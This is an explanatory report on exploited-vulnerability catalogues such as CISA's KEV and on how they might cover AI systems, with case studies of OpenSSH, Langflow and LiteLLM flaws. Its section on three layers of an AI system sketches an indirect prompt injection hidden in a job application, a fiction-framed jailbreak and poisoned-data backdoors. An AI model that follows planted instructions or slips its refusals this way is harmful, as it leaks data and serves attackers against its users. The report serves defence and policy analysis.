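# Known-exploited vulnerability lists for AI systems: whether and how they could be built

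## What an exploited-vulnerability list does and why AI raises new questions

A known-exploited vulnerability list is a public register of security flaws that attackers have used in real attacks. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker do something the system's owner does not permit. The best-known list is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept since 2021. Security companies keep other lists, some of them longer. Flaws in the software around AI models now appear on these lists, but attacks on the models themselves fit these lists badly, partly because of what the lists are for.

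Exploited-vulnerability lists address the problem of having a large number of vulnerabilities to fix. Under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, a publicly disclosed vulnerability gets a serial number called a CVE identifier, and the number of identifiers is the usual measure of how much there is to fix. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). CVE.ICU, a site that tallies the same records, showed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In June, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) still expected about 66,000 for the year (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026).

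Attackers use very few disclosed vulnerabilities. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4 per cent and calls it stable, though CyberScoop reported the company's figure for 2025 as 1 per cent, or 422 flaws. FIRST's forecast also distinguishes the mass of disclosures from the much smaller number of flaws that attackers use or soon will.

Both numbers in that fraction are uncertain. VulnCheck has added 1,363 flaws to its own exploited list this year, while NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* counted 283 that CISA had confirmed, or about three per thousand. "One in a hundred" therefore includes only flaws that somebody caught attackers using, and the figure depends on who was watching. Epoch AI (2026) points out that the total number of flaws also rose, without any matching change in danger, after the Linux project began assigning identifiers to thousands of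 routine bug fixes in 2024.

Much of this year's growth comes from AI tools that search code for flaws. A bug that a language model discovers in a web browser is still an ordinary browser bug, rather than a flaw in an AI system, and attackers seem to treat it like any other. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reported that attackers had used 14, or 1.3 per cent, of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credited to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026. That is roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities.

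Defenders can also rank vulnerabilities by two scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, but *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), according to CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro*, is a statistical model that estimates each day the probability, from 0 to 1, that somebody will observe exploitation activity for a vulnerability in the next 30 days. An exploited-vulnerability list instead records exploitation that has already happened. FIRST, which runs EPSS, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that evidence of exploitation, where it exists, should supersede the EPSS estimate.

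The KEV catalogue has begun to influence other institutions too. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, whose analysts add detail to CVE records. In April its staff conceded that they could not keep up, and the database now prioritises flaws in the KEV catalogue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*.

### One flaw from discovery to listing

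Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to remote machines. In the autumn of 2026, Özgün Kültekin, a researcher at Wakefield, reported a flaw in it. On systems that use a compact code library called musl and lack a common login-checking component, OpenSSH accepted any sufficiently long password for accounts that should not accept any password. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the flaw mostly affected Alpine Linux and many of the ready-made packages that developers build on it.

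The flaw was already public and had a nickname before it was given its number, CVE-2026-123158. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set out who assigns these numbers. A numbering authority is an organisation permitted to assign them within a stated field, and many are software makers covering their own products. The authority closest to the product has the first chance to assign a number. If a flaw is already public and that authority declines, or does not answer within 72 hours, a body higher in the programme decides whether the vulnerability is real and, if so, directs another authority to assign the number. If the maker is not an authority, MITRE, the non-profit assigner of last resort, takes requests from the maker, or from the discoverer if the maker will not cooperate.

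At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a CVE record identifies a flaw but does not establish whether anyone should fix it before other flaws.

OpenSSH version 10.6p2 fixed the vulnerability. Fixes and public descriptions also help attackers, who can work out from them what was wrong. A proof of concept usually comes next, which is code or a procedure showing that someone can exploit the vulnerability. In this case the description is nearly a proof of concept, since the attack consists of typing a long password.

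GreyNoise, a company that runs honeypots (decoy systems set up to record attacks), then saw a group it tracks as GT10 break into its decoys in Southeast Asia and install a backdoor, a hidden way back in. This was successful exploitation, though only of decoys. Another company, Previdian, saw attempts from thirteen addresses in nine countries, which is weaker evidence because an attempt may fail. On 9 November CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue and gave federal agencies three days to patch.

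The pace was fast but not extraordinary. VulnCheck's median time from a CVE's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, and for nearly a quarter of newly listed flaws, the evidence of exploitation dated from the day of publication or earlier. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* reports that VulnCheck's honeypots recorded an attempt to exploit flaws in a supermarket refrigeration controller an hour and forty minutes after the flaws appeared in the US database.

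### Three layers of an AI system

An attacker can enter an AI system at three levels, and only the lowest resembles the OpenSSH case throughout.

The bottom layer is infrastructure software, the ordinary programs that run, connect or serve AI models. Suppose a university server loads models for researchers and accepts a file format that can contain a program alongside the model. An attacker uploads a file labelled as a translation model, and when the server opens it, the hidden program runs with the server's privileges. The attack does not depend on the model's behaviour. The university can install a corrected version of the software or switch to a safer format.

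Above that is the application or agent built around a model. An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. Suppose a company's recruiters use an agent that reads job applications and can search and send email. An applicant adds a line in white type on a white page, telling the agent to find the latest salary offers and email them to a given address. The recruiter doesn't notice the line, but the model reads it with the rest of the application, and the agent sends the email.

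That attack is an indirect prompt injection. A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions, and this one is indirect because the text was in a document the model was reading, not typed to it by someone. The attack works because the model receives instructions and the material it reads in the same form. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a dictionary of types of flaw (CVE numbers individual ones), has an entry for the problem. According to CIRCL's copy, *CWE 1427*, the cause is that the model often has no way to tell which language in its prompt is malicious.

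The third level is the model itself. Suppose a chatbot's maker has trained it to refuse to write fraudulent emails. A user asks for a scene from a novel in which a swindler dictates such an email word for word, and the chatbot writes it. The user's request is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its own safety rules. The applicant in the earlier example hijacked somebody else's agent, but here the attacker is the user, and the only rule broken is the maker's. Someone can also plant a backdoor in a model by slipping bad examples into its training data. The backdoor stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input.

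Specialists classify these flaws differently. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted the CVE list from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks on AI. A working group of the CVE programme has been drafting guidance on when AI flaws deserve identifiers, and minutes of the CVE Board record the group's view that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. AI vendors' policies give more weight to models. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how vendors handle flaw reports, extracted 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities from these policies and found that 41 per cent were defined as exploits of models. However, these were mentions in policy documents, not flaws that anyone had found, and vendors often disagreed on which of them they would accept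 reports about.

### What the cases have to test

The OpenSSH flaw passed through the system easily because it was clear which software had the flaw, that attackers had used it, what an administrator should do, and who had seen the attacks. Any of these can be unclear for an attack on an AI system.

An entry for the recruiters' agent could name the agent, the model inside it, or the technique of hiding text in documents. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model should almost never get its own identifier. It proposes two tests: whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is peculiar to that model, so that an identifier would help users fix it. In NVIDIA's view, most attacks fail both tests because they exploit what all such models do. It compares them to SQL injection, where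 the fault lies with the website that passes a visitor's text to its database as a command, not with the database. NVIDIA's one exception is a deliberately poisoned model, which is a discrete object that people can track.

The analogy is weaker for prompt injection than for the other attacks NVIDIA discusses, because agent builders lack the reliable methods website programmers have for keeping a visitor's text separate from commands. Under the CVE rules, when a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality, each vulnerable implementation gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use that functionality. Otherwise, one identifier covers them all. Prompt injection would therefore produce thousands of entries if untrusted text can ever safely go into a language model, and only one if it can't.

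The CVE rules do not exclude AI as such. Numbering authorities may not decide on the type of technology alone, and they should lean towards assigning a number when they cannot reach a clear decision. Jailbreaks are less likely to qualify, because the rules advise against treating the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability. The rules do not mention jailbreaks, but a model's trained refusals look very much like such a technique. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) places poisoned datasets and backdoored models outside the CVE programme's traditional scope and calls for a catalogue and identification system that would include them. The current rules are slightly broader than that, since they let an authority treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability.

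In a Help Net Security interview, *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them*, Ryan Dewhurst, who runs the exploited-vulnerability list KEVIntel, ranked the kinds of evidence that a flaw has been exploited. He put incident reports first, then honeypot hits, then internet-wide scanning, and put talk of proofs of concept last, as the evidence most often over-trusted. People now ask language models to write exploit code from only a description of a flaw, and the result often looks right but does nothing. His sensors then record attacks made with code that could never have worked. KEVIntel therefore has a researcher reproduce the attack in a laboratory. Reproduction is less conclusive when the target is a language model, because the same text may succeed on one try and fail on the next.

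Readers of a list may be unable to fix some AI flaws themselves. Alpine's users could install the new OpenSSH or turn off password logins, and the university can update its server. But when an AI product runs on its provider's own machines, only the provider can install a fix, and customers may not learn of the flaw until it is gone. For a jailbreak, there may be no corrected version to install. An entry for such a flaw could still tell readers to look for signs of past intrusion, but that wouldn't help them decide what to fix first.

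Several companies saw the OpenSSH attacks on their own sensors, and none needed the OpenSSH developers' permission to publish. When an AI assistant is hijacked, the evidence is mainly in the provider's logs and perhaps the customer's. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between established disclosure practice and AI security, lists ownership of a vulnerability among the unresolved problems. Providers may also have reasons to keep quiet. Dewhurst has seen makers of ordinary software publish advisories that denied a flaw had been exploited while listing technical traces from real incidents.

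## The US catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities

CISA opened the KEV catalogue on 3 November 2021 with 287 entries. Five years later it held 1,766, according to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026). Each new entry obliges more than a hundred federal agencies to act, which explains much about which flaws CISA lists.

### What a flaw needs to get in

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires that a flaw have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that attackers have actively exploited it in the wild, and a clear remediation action, such as an update from the maker. When CISA (2026) restated these requirements in May, it worded the third as "clear mitigation guidance". The newer wording is looser, because CISA uses "mitigation" to mean a temporary measure that prevents exploitation, but CISA did not present it as a change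 of policy.

The CVE identifier lets users match an entry to their scanners and inventories, as Tod Beardsley explains in *KEVology*, a paper for the security company runZero. Beardsley used to head the CISA section that runs the catalogue. CISA sometimes lists a flaw before its CVE record is public, while the status is still "reserved". But it cannot list a flaw that has no CVE number, so the CVE programme's decisions about AI flaws also determine what CISA can list. CISA cannot list a jailbreak that no authority will number, however many people use it.

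CISA uses "exploitation" in a narrower sense than usual. It requires reliable evidence that someone, intending to succeed, executed malicious code in the wild on a system without its owner's permission. Attacks that fail, for instance because the target isn't vulnerable, count as "attempted exploitation". So do break-ins to honeypots, even when the attacker's code runs, because the attacker gets no real information from a decoy. The OpenSSH intrusions that GreyNoise recorded were therefore only attempts, but attempts are enough to meet the catalogue's exploitation requirement.

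Scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not count as exploitation. CISA accepts that publishing a proof of concept makes attacks more likely, but it does not treat publication as evidence that an attack has happened.

In practice, CISA does not apply the phrase "malicious code" literally. In December 2025 it listed CVE-2025-14847, a flaw in the MongoDB database that is rated as affecting only confidentiality, meaning that an attacker can read data but not change it. The OpenSSH attack needed only a long password. A strict reading of the definition would exclude prompt injection, where the attacker sends plain language, but these two entries suggest that CISA might not read it strictly.

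For most entries, the required action is to install the maker's update. If the maker no longer supports the product, or nobody can update it, agencies must remove it from their networks. Beardsley adds that CISA also accepts configuration changes, but leaves out flaws for which no realistic measure exists. *KEVology* gives the example of CVE-2022-21894, the Windows flaw known as BlackLotus, which was still missing from the catalogue when Beardsley wrote. The National Security Agency has published a guide to containing it, but following the guide takes effort and expertise, and CISA could hardly tell agencies to remove Windows. An AI assistant is easier to do without than Windows, so by the same reasoning an unfixable flaw in one might qualify, with removal as the required action.

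Beardsley also says that a flaw must matter to US federal civilian interests, a condition that CISA's public page does not count among the tests. In Beardsley's broad reading, these interests include critical infrastructure, technology that federal systems commonly incorporate, and sometimes infrastructure that state governments or close allies run. A flaw in a video game would presumably not qualify. Flaws in AI products have qualified, including flaws in the agent builder Langflow and the model gateway LiteLLM.

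### Where the evidence comes from

Most additions to the catalogue rely on intelligence from other organisations, dozens to hundreds of them by Beardsley's account. The questions and answers in CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive behind the catalogue, describe CISA's sources. Security companies, researchers and partner governments report directly to CISA, which meets them to review what they have. Its analysts search public sources every day. It also buys subscriptions to threat intelligence platforms, which carry honeypot detections and malware sightings. Some entries come from its own incident response work.

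How much CISA checks a report of exploitation depends on its source. If a maker's own advisory says that attackers have exploited its product, CISA treats the claim as accurate. If the claim comes from a news outlet, an academic paper or another company, analysts trace it back to its original source. If doubt remains, they keep the flaw on an internal list and wait. A maker's confirmation is therefore the quickest way onto the catalogue, and when a maker stays silent, CISA depends on outsiders who saw the attack. Beardsley says that makers differ a great deal, with some reporting quickly because a listing pushes their customers to patch, and others fearing for their reputation.

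In a 2023 blog post that SC Media (2026) quotes, Beardsley and two CISA colleagues described "chasing whispers of exploitation" around the internet and investigating to tell real attacks from scanning. Finding out whether a fix existed could take days.

On 21 May 2026 CISA opened a web form through which anyone can nominate a flaw. Submitters give the CVE number, evidence of exploitation and mitigation guidance, and, according to CIO Dive, say whether the flaw affects several makers or products. Outsiders could already nominate flaws by email, but nobody outside CISA knows how many entries resulted, as Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys pointed out in The Record's *CISA to allow researchers to report vulnerabilities to exploited bugs catalog*. Dani also asked how CISA would keep out false reports.

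Readers of the catalogue cannot check the evidence of exploitation for themselves. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) lists the fields in an entry as the identifier, maker, product, description, required action and due date, none of which records who saw the attack or when. SecurityWeek could find no public report of exploitation for some older flaws, and CISA replied that attackers had used every listed flaw in real attacks.

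CISA removes a flaw from the catalogue only if the vendor's update does more harm than the flaw would, and restores it once the vendor fixes the update. A listing therefore means that the flaw has been exploited at some time. CISA says that adding an old flaw does not mean the agency is seeing attacks now.

### What a listing sets in motion

A binding operational directive is a compulsory instruction to federal civilian agencies. BOD 22-01, issued in November 2021, set up the catalogue and required agencies to fix the vulnerabilities on it within two weeks by default, or within six months if the CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA could shorten these periods in cases of grave risk. CISA granted no waivers, and an agency that could not patch in time had to remove or isolate the affected machine. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based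 on Risk*, agencies that missed a deadline faced no penalty.

The directive also covered systems that outside companies hosted on an agency's behalf. The agency had to ask its provider whether it had fixed a listed flaw, and a commercial provider had to report its status back. A similar rule for hosted AI services would let customers require a provider to say whether it had fixed a flaw that they cannot fix themselves.

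Three weeks became the usual deadline during 2022, and in the year before May 2026 CISA increasingly set deadlines of three days or even 24 hours. On 10 June 2026 it issued BOD 26-04, which it describes as harmonising and improving BOD 22-01 and an older directive on internet-facing systems. One reason CISA (2026) gave was that the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the vulnerability was shrinking, and it expected AI to shorten that time further.

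BOD 26-04 replaces the single deadline for each entry with a calculation from four yes-or-no variables. These are whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether the affected machine is publicly exposed (strangers can reach it over a public network), whether attackers can reliably automate the attack from reconnaissance through to exploitation, and whether the attack gives them total rather than partial control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the outcome for all sixteen combinations. Comparing the pairs that differ only in KEV listing shows how listing changes the outcome.

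| Publicly exposed | Attackers can automate it | Control gained | Deadline if unlisted | Deadline if listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | partial | next major upgrade | 14 days |
| no | no | total | next major upgrade | 14 days |
| yes | no | partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| no | yes | partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| no | yes | total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| yes | no | total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
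| yes | yes | partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| yes | yes | total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

Listing a flaw shortens its patching deadline in seven of the eight pairs. In the eighth, the unlisted flaw already has a three-day deadline, and listing adds a forensic check, in which the agency looks for signs of a break-in before the patch. Only listed flaws require this check. Agencies must patch listed flaws within 14 days, but an unlisted flaw on an internal machine can wait until the machine's next major upgrade if attackers cannot automate the attack.

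The definition of partial control includes attacks that give only a low chance of total control. An unreliable prompt injection could therefore get a slower deadline, even if it gives the attacker total control when it succeeds.

According to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, the accompanying guidance recommends that in the most urgent cases agencies decide within two hours of a listing whether the three-day rule and the forensic check apply. It also recommends that they preserve evidence and then patch within 24 hours, and report on any intrusion by the end of the third day. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt them. Wiley Rein also notes that the guidance does not address flaws that attackers are using before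 CISA lists them, or flaws with no patch. Both situations are likely with AI products.

A listing also gives a flaw priority for enrichment at the National Vulnerability Database, where staff add severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and that staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year. Since 15 April 2026, KEV flaws have shared priority with flaws in critical software and in software that the federal government uses. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) explains that a 2021 executive order defines critical software, which includes operating systems and systems that manage logins. NIST aims to enrich KEV entries within one business day, according to ITPro.

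NIST puts everything else in the lowest-priority category, with no date for enrichment, though anyone may email to ask it to enrich a particular record. A flaw in an AI tool that no federal agency runs, and that falls outside the critical categories, would normally get a full analysis only through such a request or a KEV listing. Because CISA also wants federal relevance, a listing is hard to get for the products that need it.

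### Whether listing speeds up patching

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), written for the security ratings company Bitsight, is the best-known comparison of how long listed and unlisted flaws persist. Bitsight's external scans of the internet could detect about a fifth of the listed flaws, across more than a million organisations. Edwards used survival analysis, which can estimate how long flaws last even when some are still present at the end of the study. Half of the detections of listed flaws had gone after 174 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted flaws, so listed flaws disappeared about 3.5 times as fast.

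Part of that difference is due to severity. Nearly 60 per cent of the listed flaws in the sample had a CVSS rating of critical, against 30 per cent of the others, and organisations fix critical flaws sooner whether or not they are listed. When Edwards compared flaws of equal severity, the advantage fell to 2.6 times for critical flaws and 1.8 times for high ones, and almost vanished for medium ones. Even the adjusted figures do not separate the effect of the listing from that of the attacks that led to it. A flaw under attack gets press coverage and urgent advice from its maker, so administrators might have hurried to fix it even if CISA had not listed it.

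Edwards's comparison of federal agencies with other organisations comes closer to isolating the effect of the rule, because both groups face the same listed flaws and read the same news, but only the agencies have a binding deadline. Agencies fixed 63 per cent more of the flaws on time, a gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met it in 53.6 per cent of cases and others in 34.2 per cent. Some of the gap could arise because agencies may differ from other organisations in staffing and in the systems they run, but this is the strongest evidence that the obligation has an effect beyond that of the information alone. Overall, organisations met the deadline for only 40 per cent of listed flaws.

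More recent figures are worse. Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report covered more than 13,000 organisations in 2025. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026), they had fully fixed 26 per cent of their KEV flaws, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to patch a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43.

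Verizon also tracked instances, each one a single flaw on a single machine, and counted the days from when CISA listed the flaw. The data came partly from Qualys. SC Media reports that 69 per cent of instances remained unpatched after seven days in 2025, compared with 71 per cent in 2023. After 28 days the figure was 35 per cent in both years. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a lower 28-day figure of 27 per cent for 2024.

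Verizon's figure of 43 days and Bitsight's of 174 can both be right because they cover different organisations. Bitsight's covers any organisation with a machine on the internet, including those that have lost track of the machine. Organisations whose patching records reach Verizon presumably use software that tracks patches, and are likely to be better at patching.

Abbasi attributes the reversal to volume. Qualys counted 68.7 million instances of KEV flaws in its 2022 data and 527.3 million in 2025, and organisations closed more of them in 2025 than in any previous year. Abbasi has a commercial interest here, since Qualys offers the automated patching that the article recommends, but the counts point to a limit on any list of exploited vulnerabilities. The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to deal with in 2025, up from 11. A list speeds up patching by helping people decide what to leave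 for later, and each addition makes it slightly less useful for that.

The Verizon data also show that some organisations patch flaws before CISA adds them to the catalogue. In 2025 they patched 63.7 million instances this early, 30 per cent more than the year before, but the share of the total fell from 16.6 to 12.1 per cent.

### Late, incomplete and tilted towards federal needs

Critics have called the catalogue "a trailing indicator" since 2023, when CISA was late to warn about several flaws. VulnCheck says that for most of the flaws on both its list and CISA's, it had evidence of exploitation before CISA did, often days or months earlier and sometimes years earlier. VulnCheck competes with CISA for readers, so it has an interest in making this claim. The claim is also hard to check, because the catalogue shows when a flaw was listed but not when it was attacked. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy,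 who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, had this problem when they tried to date the first exploitation of 3,756 vulnerabilities from public records. For nearly two-thirds of them, the earliest date they could find was the day a catalogue listed the flaw. More than a thousand of the dates fell on days when a catalogue added or imported a backlog, and attacks on those flaws had begun earlier, often years earlier.

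CISA says it updates the catalogue within 24 hours of having evidence of exploitation. Most of the delay critics complain of comes before CISA has that evidence, either because nobody has noticed the attack or because the people who noticed it have not told CISA. The nomination form can help only with the second cause.

CISA's catalogue also lacks many flaws that other lists include. VulnCheck said that its free list held 876 more flaws than CISA's, or 81 per cent more, when it opened in February 2024. By May 2025 VulnCheck's list had passed 3,600, which the company put at 173 per cent more than CISA's. The gap is still growing. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, whereas CISA's catalogue grew by about 280 entries between mid-January and early November. Previdian, formerly Dewhurst's KEVIntel, is also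 larger than CISA's catalogue. It had 3,302 records in early November 2026, and Dewhurst told Help Net Security that over a thousand of its flaws were absent from CISA's. The Shadowserver Foundation's honeypot feed, with 1,283 entries, and the European Union's catalogue, with 82, are smaller. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy combined these lists, except VulnCheck's, with other reported sightings and got 3,758 vulnerabilities. CISA's 1,766 entries amount to about 47 per cent of that total.

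A larger list is not necessarily more accurate. The same researchers found that one of their collectors had recorded the publication of exploit code as exploitation, and that this mistake accounted for 40 per cent of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. CISA excludes proofs of concept to prevent this confusion. Some of the researchers' sightings also came from Telegram posts that a language model had classified. CISA's catalogue is certainly missing many exploited flaws, but the raw differences between lists probably overstate how many.

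Beardsley's defence is that the lists do different jobs. VulnCheck wants to help customers detect attacks, so it needs neither a patch nor any federal connection before it adds a flaw. Its customers may ignore entries that do not concern them, but federal agencies may not ignore CISA's. Beardsley calls every CISA entry "a million-dollar bug" because it sets off work across the civilian government, and a mistaken one would waste public money and damage CISA's reputation. On this view, CISA's list omits flaws largely because people can be ordered to follow it.

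This is convincing for agencies but less so for everyone else. Private companies, state governments and foreign governments have adopted the catalogue, NIST uses it to prioritise its work, and CISA calls it "the authoritative source" of vulnerabilities exploited in the wild. Dewhurst advises private companies to treat it as an authoritative signal, but one that is incomplete and biased towards US federal agencies. CISA itself recommends in BOD 22-01 against using the catalogue as the only criterion. That advice is particularly relevant to a company that runs AI tools the government does not use, because it can infer almost nothing from their absence from the catalogue.

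Some critics object to how the catalogue treats flaws after listing them. Empirical Security's *The KEV Paradox* advises against a tight deadline for a flaw that CISA listed a year ago unless there is recent evidence of attacks. Beardsley found that only 483 of the 1,488 entries in January 2026, or 32 per cent, would let an attacker take over a machine directly from the network without a login or any action by a user. The others are useful for later stages of an intrusion or depend on a victim's mistake, and Beardsley advises readers outside the federal government against treating all entries as equally urgent. BOD 26-04 partly addresses these objections by weighing exposure and impact alongside the listing, but it does not consider when the last attack occurred.

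## Langflow and LiteLLM: AI software already on the US list

By 2 September 2026, CISA had listed nine flaws in the AI infrastructure programs Langflow and LiteLLM. These programs are therefore the best test of how well the existing catalogue works for AI products.

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents with little or no coding. A user drags boxes onto a canvas and connects them, perhaps one for a language model, one for a customer database and one that sends email, and Langflow runs the resulting workflow on a server. It has more than 145,000 GitHub stars, which developers use to bookmark projects, according to *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), a report by the cloud security company Sysdig.

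LiteLLM is a gateway that takes requests from a company's applications in a single format and passes them on to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or one of about a hundred other providers. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, it lets companies change provider without rewriting their code, and manage keys and costs in one place. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports 97 million downloads a month, though automated builds usually inflate such figures.

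Both programs store credentials because they have to log in to other services. LiteLLM keeps the API keys for every AI provider its owner uses. An API key is a secret string sent with each request to identify the customer. Researchers at the security company Check Point, quoted in TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, note that such a key gives direct, billable access with no further login. A thief can therefore run up the victim's bill without breaking into OpenAI or Anthropic. Langflow servers typically hold provider keys too, along with cloud credentials and database passwords, so the damage can spread further. Field Effect's *Langflow vulnerability chain under active exploitation* (2026) adds that if a contractor runs one Langflow server for several clients, a break-in may expose all of them.

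### The nine entries

The table gives the dates for each flaw. A dash means that the reports behind the table give no date.

| Flaw | Weakness | Disclosed | First reported attack | Listed | Federal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Langflow** | | | | | |
| CVE-2025-3248 | missing login check | 7 April 2025 | – | 5 May 2025 | 26 May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | missing login check, code injection | 17 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 8 April 2026 |
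| CVE-2025-34291 | trust in requests from other websites | December 2025 | – | 21 May 2026 | 4 June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | missing ownership check | – | – | 7 July 2026 | – |
| CVE-2026-0770 | missing login check | – | – | 21 July 2026 | – |
| CVE-2026-9198 | login bypass, code injection | 2 July 2026 | – | 4 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 |
| **LiteLLM** | | | | | |
| CVE-2026-42208 | SQL injection | April 2026 | end of April 2026 | 8 May 2026 | – |
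| CVE-2026-42271 | command injection | – | – | 8 June 2026 | 22 June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-59822 | faulty login check | June 2026 | – | 2 September 2026 | 16 September 2026 |

Several of the listing dates come from Expel, a security company that tracks flaws in AI products. The date for CVE-2026-9198 is 4 August in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) but 5 August according to Expel and The Hacker News (2026).

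Vumetric's *Critical Langflow Flaw Added to CISA KEV List Amid Ongoing Exploitation Evidence* (2025) dates the publication of the 2025 flaw to 7 April. The security company Horizon3.ai found it, according to Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (2025). Langflow had a function that ran users' code while checking it, and anyone on the network could call it without logging in. The developers fixed this by requiring a login. CVE-2026-9198, which IBM disclosed fifteen months later, is a chain of two flaws, each with its own CVE number. One gets an attacker past the login, and the other is in the same code-checking function, which the 2025 fix had put behind a login but not made safe.

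The remaining Langflow flaws also come from failing to check who is making a request. Obsidian Security described CVE-2025-34291 in December 2025, according to Adlam (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2025-34291*. If a logged-in user visited a malicious web page, that page could act in Langflow on the user's behalf. Expel explains that, in CVE-2026-55255, Langflow checked that users had logged in but not that they owned the workflow they were trying to run.

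CVE-2026-42208 was a flaw in how LiteLLM verified a caller's API key. The program put the key straight into a database query, so an attacker could use a specially written key to read the database and perhaps change it. Attackers were exploiting the flaw within days, according to *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026).

The other two LiteLLM flaws involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that CVE-2026-42271 let any user with a valid key, however limited their permissions, run commands on the server through functions meant for testing tool connections. CVE-2026-59822 let an outsider with a made-up credential open a session and possibly reach the connected tools. Corgea (2026) dates the disclosure of CVE-2026-59822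 to June, while NVD's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) was published on 8 July. CISA listed the flaw in September.

### CVE-2026-33017 from advisory to listing

Langflow users can make their workflows public for strangers to run, so the function that prepares a public workflow intentionally requires no login. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33017*, the function also mistakenly accepted a workflow sent by the visitor in place of the saved one, and ran any code in it without isolating that code from the rest of the server. Requiring a login, the remedy for the 2025 flaw, would have defeated the purpose of public workflows, so in version 1.9.0 the developers instead stopped the function from accepting strangers' code.

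The project published its advisory on GitHub on 17 March 2026, at 20:05 UTC. Within hours, Sysdig had set up honeypots running vulnerable copies of Langflow with several cloud providers. The first attack reached them 20 hours after the advisory. Nobody had yet posted working exploit code on GitHub, and Sysdig concluded that the attackers had built their own from the advisory, which described the faulty function in enough detail to make this possible.

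Six internet addresses attacked the honeypots in the 48 hours after the advisory. Four sent identical requests that only tested whether a server was vulnerable, and Sysdig thinks one operator with an automated scanner was behind all four. The other two looked through files, and about 25 hours after the advisory one of them copied the settings where Langflow deployments usually keep passwords and keys. Both sent their findings to the same server. The six addresses may therefore represent only two attackers, and they attacked only decoys. This is enough for a listing, but it falls short of the compromised "AI pipelines" in the report's title.

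The CVE record appeared on 20 March, so defenders who relied on CVE records learned of the flaw at least a day and a half after the first attack. Sysdig published its findings on 19 March and noted that CISA had not yet listed the flaw. CISA listed it on 25 March and gave agencies two weeks to address it.

The catalogue entry links to the maker's advisory and to NVD, but not to any account of the attacks. CISA's separate annotations to the CVE record do link to Sysdig's report, so the honeypot evidence probably contributed to the decision. GCVE (2026), a European vulnerability database that republishes CISA's entries, gives the date of first exploitation as 25 March, which is the date of the listing and a week after the attack that Sysdig recorded.

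CISA also noted that attackers could automate the attack and that it gave them total control. Many companies would put a tool like Langflow on an internal server, where the June directive allows three days to fix a flaw with those ratings if CISA has listed it and 60 days if it has not.

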